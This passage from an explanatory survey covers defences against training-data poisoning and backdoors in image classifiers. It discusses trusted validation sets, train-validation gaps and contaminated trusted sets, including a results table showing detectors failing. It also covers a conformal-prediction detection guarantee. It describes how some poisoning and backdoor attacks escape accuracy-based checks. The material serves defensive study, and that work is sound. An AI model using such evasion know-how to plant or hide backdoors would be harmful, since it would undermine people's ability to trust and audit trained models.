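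The two groups studied different kinds of poison. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, no filter restricted the attacker, and the poison made the parameters of unpenalised models larger, which a penalty directly counteracts. Koh and colleagues' poison had to pass the filter, and they did not redesign the poison for each penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the different threat models rule out a direct comparison.

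Koh and colleagues also did not let the victim choose the penalty strength λ using trusted data. A victim who did so would choose a weaker penalty whenever a stronger one raised the loss on that data. For any given poison, the best λ in the search range does at least as well on the trusted set as any fixed λ in that range. It does at least roughly as well in deployment only if the trusted set is large enough and representative.

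### The gap between training and validation performance

The defender can also use a trusted set to detect poisoning. The victim's model learns to fit the clean and poison points together, so its training performance may look normal, but an indiscriminate attacker has chosen the poison to make the model do badly on untouched data. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian et al., 2026) argues that traditional poisoning is less threatening than people commonly believe, because this gap between training and validation performance can alert the victim.

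The more an attack lowers accuracy on trusted validation data, the clearer the warning to the defender. In one comparison, an existing method of altering training images reduced a network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89 to 27 per cent with the largest changes allowed, but only to 87 per cent with the smallest.

Some gap is normal even without poison, so the victim needs to know how large a gap to expect, for instance from earlier training runs. The trusted set must also be large enough to show a change. With 100 trusted images and a true error rate of 2 per cent, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.4 percentage points, almost as large as the 1.5-point rise that total gradient descent ascent caused in the three-layer MNIST network. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.14 points.

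Average accuracy is a poor way to detect attacks with narrow aims. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that a targeted attack may affect only one input, while a backdoor has no effect on clean validation images because they lack the trigger. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor planted in 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. The trigger worked 99.8 per cent of the time, yet accuracy on clean test images was 94.1 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent without poison.

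He and colleagues show that normal validation accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well a model will cope with noisy or deliberately altered inputs. A gap is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but the training data may be poisoned even without one.

### When the trusted set is unrepresentative

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the trusted set represents the underlying distribution, and note that poor trusted data can limit the model's performance. In the mean estimator example, suppose the clean training and deployment means are still 1, but the trusted mean is 0.7. Even without an attack, the victim tunes the penalty until the estimate is 0.7, which raises the deployment loss by 0.045.

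If the attacker puts all four points at 10, the tuned estimate is 0.7 again and the rise is still 0.045, compared with 0.065 without a penalty. In this example, an imperfect trusted set reduces the damage from the attack but makes the model worse when there is no attack.

The same mismatch can cause a false alarm. If the victim uses no penalty and the two sets have the same variance, the loss is 0.045 higher on the trusted set than on the clean training set, even without poisoning. From the gap alone, the victim could not distinguish this natural shift from an attack. The victim can also miss a real attack, because a trusted set that lacks examples of an affected subgroup will not reveal the damage to that subgroup.

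#### Trusted sets that contain poison

The closest experiments use contaminated trusted sets, which is a different problem from clean data from the wrong distribution. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences, first with a clean trusted set and then with one that included some poisoned or mislabelled examples. One defence, MW-Net, reweights the training examples so that the model does well on the trusted set. The last column gives the result of random guessing for the two detectors and of no defence for the other methods.

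| Defence and measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Bad examples in the set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.1% | 1 of 100 | 50% |
| MNTD, detection of poisoned models (AUC) | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse, backdoor success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
| I-BAU, backdoor success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
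| MW-Net, test accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 | 70.0% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector worse than guessing. MW-Net was much less fragile. Reweighting still raised its accuracy by about 12 points when the contaminated trusted set was no cleaner than the training data, 20 per cent of which was affected by random label flipping. The harm from a flawed trusted set therefore depends heavily on how the defence uses it. These figures don't cover correctly labelled images from another source, which might do less harm than poison or might bias the weights consistently in one direction.

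Contamination is a realistic worry when people build a trusted set by inspecting untrusted data. Han and colleagues report that professional annotators in the same study missed more than 86 per cent of the poison images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

#### What the trusted examples represent

Results from Han and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, suggest that the make-up of a trusted set matters. SAGE compares each training image with a few that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags it if it resembles the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poison images in every test of targeted attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2 per cent of the training data. How the clean examples were spread across classes mattered more than how many examples were verified.

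Han and colleagues also explain why a defence with only clean examples is prone to false alarms. Without examples of poison, it has to treat every deviation from the clean data as suspicious. A legitimate image from an unfamiliar camera could look as suspicious as a poisoned one.

A small trusted set may lack some kinds of legitimate example, and data generated from it will probably lack them too. This applies to the defence in *De-Pois* (2021), which trains a generator to produce data similar to the trusted set, then uses a model trained on the generated data to judge the untrusted data. In 2018, Koh and colleagues called it an open question whether a small trusted set could stop attackers without making the victim reject clean points unlike those in the set.

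### What a guarantee of detection assumes

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective trigger attack leaves a statistically detectable difference between the clean and poisoned datasets. Their test uses conformal prediction, which lists the plausible labels for an input given a dataset. The list omits the true label at most a chosen fraction ε of the time. The test makes one list from a dataset known to be clean and another from the suspect dataset, and flags the input if the two lists share no label.

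If the two datasets were independent and clean, this would happen with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)²,

or 9.75 per cent for ε = 0.05. With that threshold and a trigger in 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the test missed 1.4 per cent of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of clean ones. For the gradient-matching attack Witches' Brew, which uses no trigger, it missed 9 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent.

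The guarantee requires the clean data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. This is weaker than assuming independent samples from one distribution, but it still rules out data that drift over time. Researchers also use conformal methods to detect ordinary distribution shift, so an alarm might reflect a change in the data source rather than an attack. The experiments did not test this, because the clean test images came from the same benchmarks as the training data.

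The proof also covers only attacks that alter existing examples to produce a chosen wrong label. It does not cover attacks that add points, which include most of the indiscriminate attacks in the bilevel literature.

In the trigger experiments, the clean reference was the training set before it was poisoned. A victim with that much trusted data could train on it instead, a point Koh and colleagues make about large trusted sets in general. The test is more useful for checking whether somebody has tampered with a dataset since it was last known to be clean. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know the minimum amount of clean data the test needs, or whether some attacks are impossible to detect without clean data.
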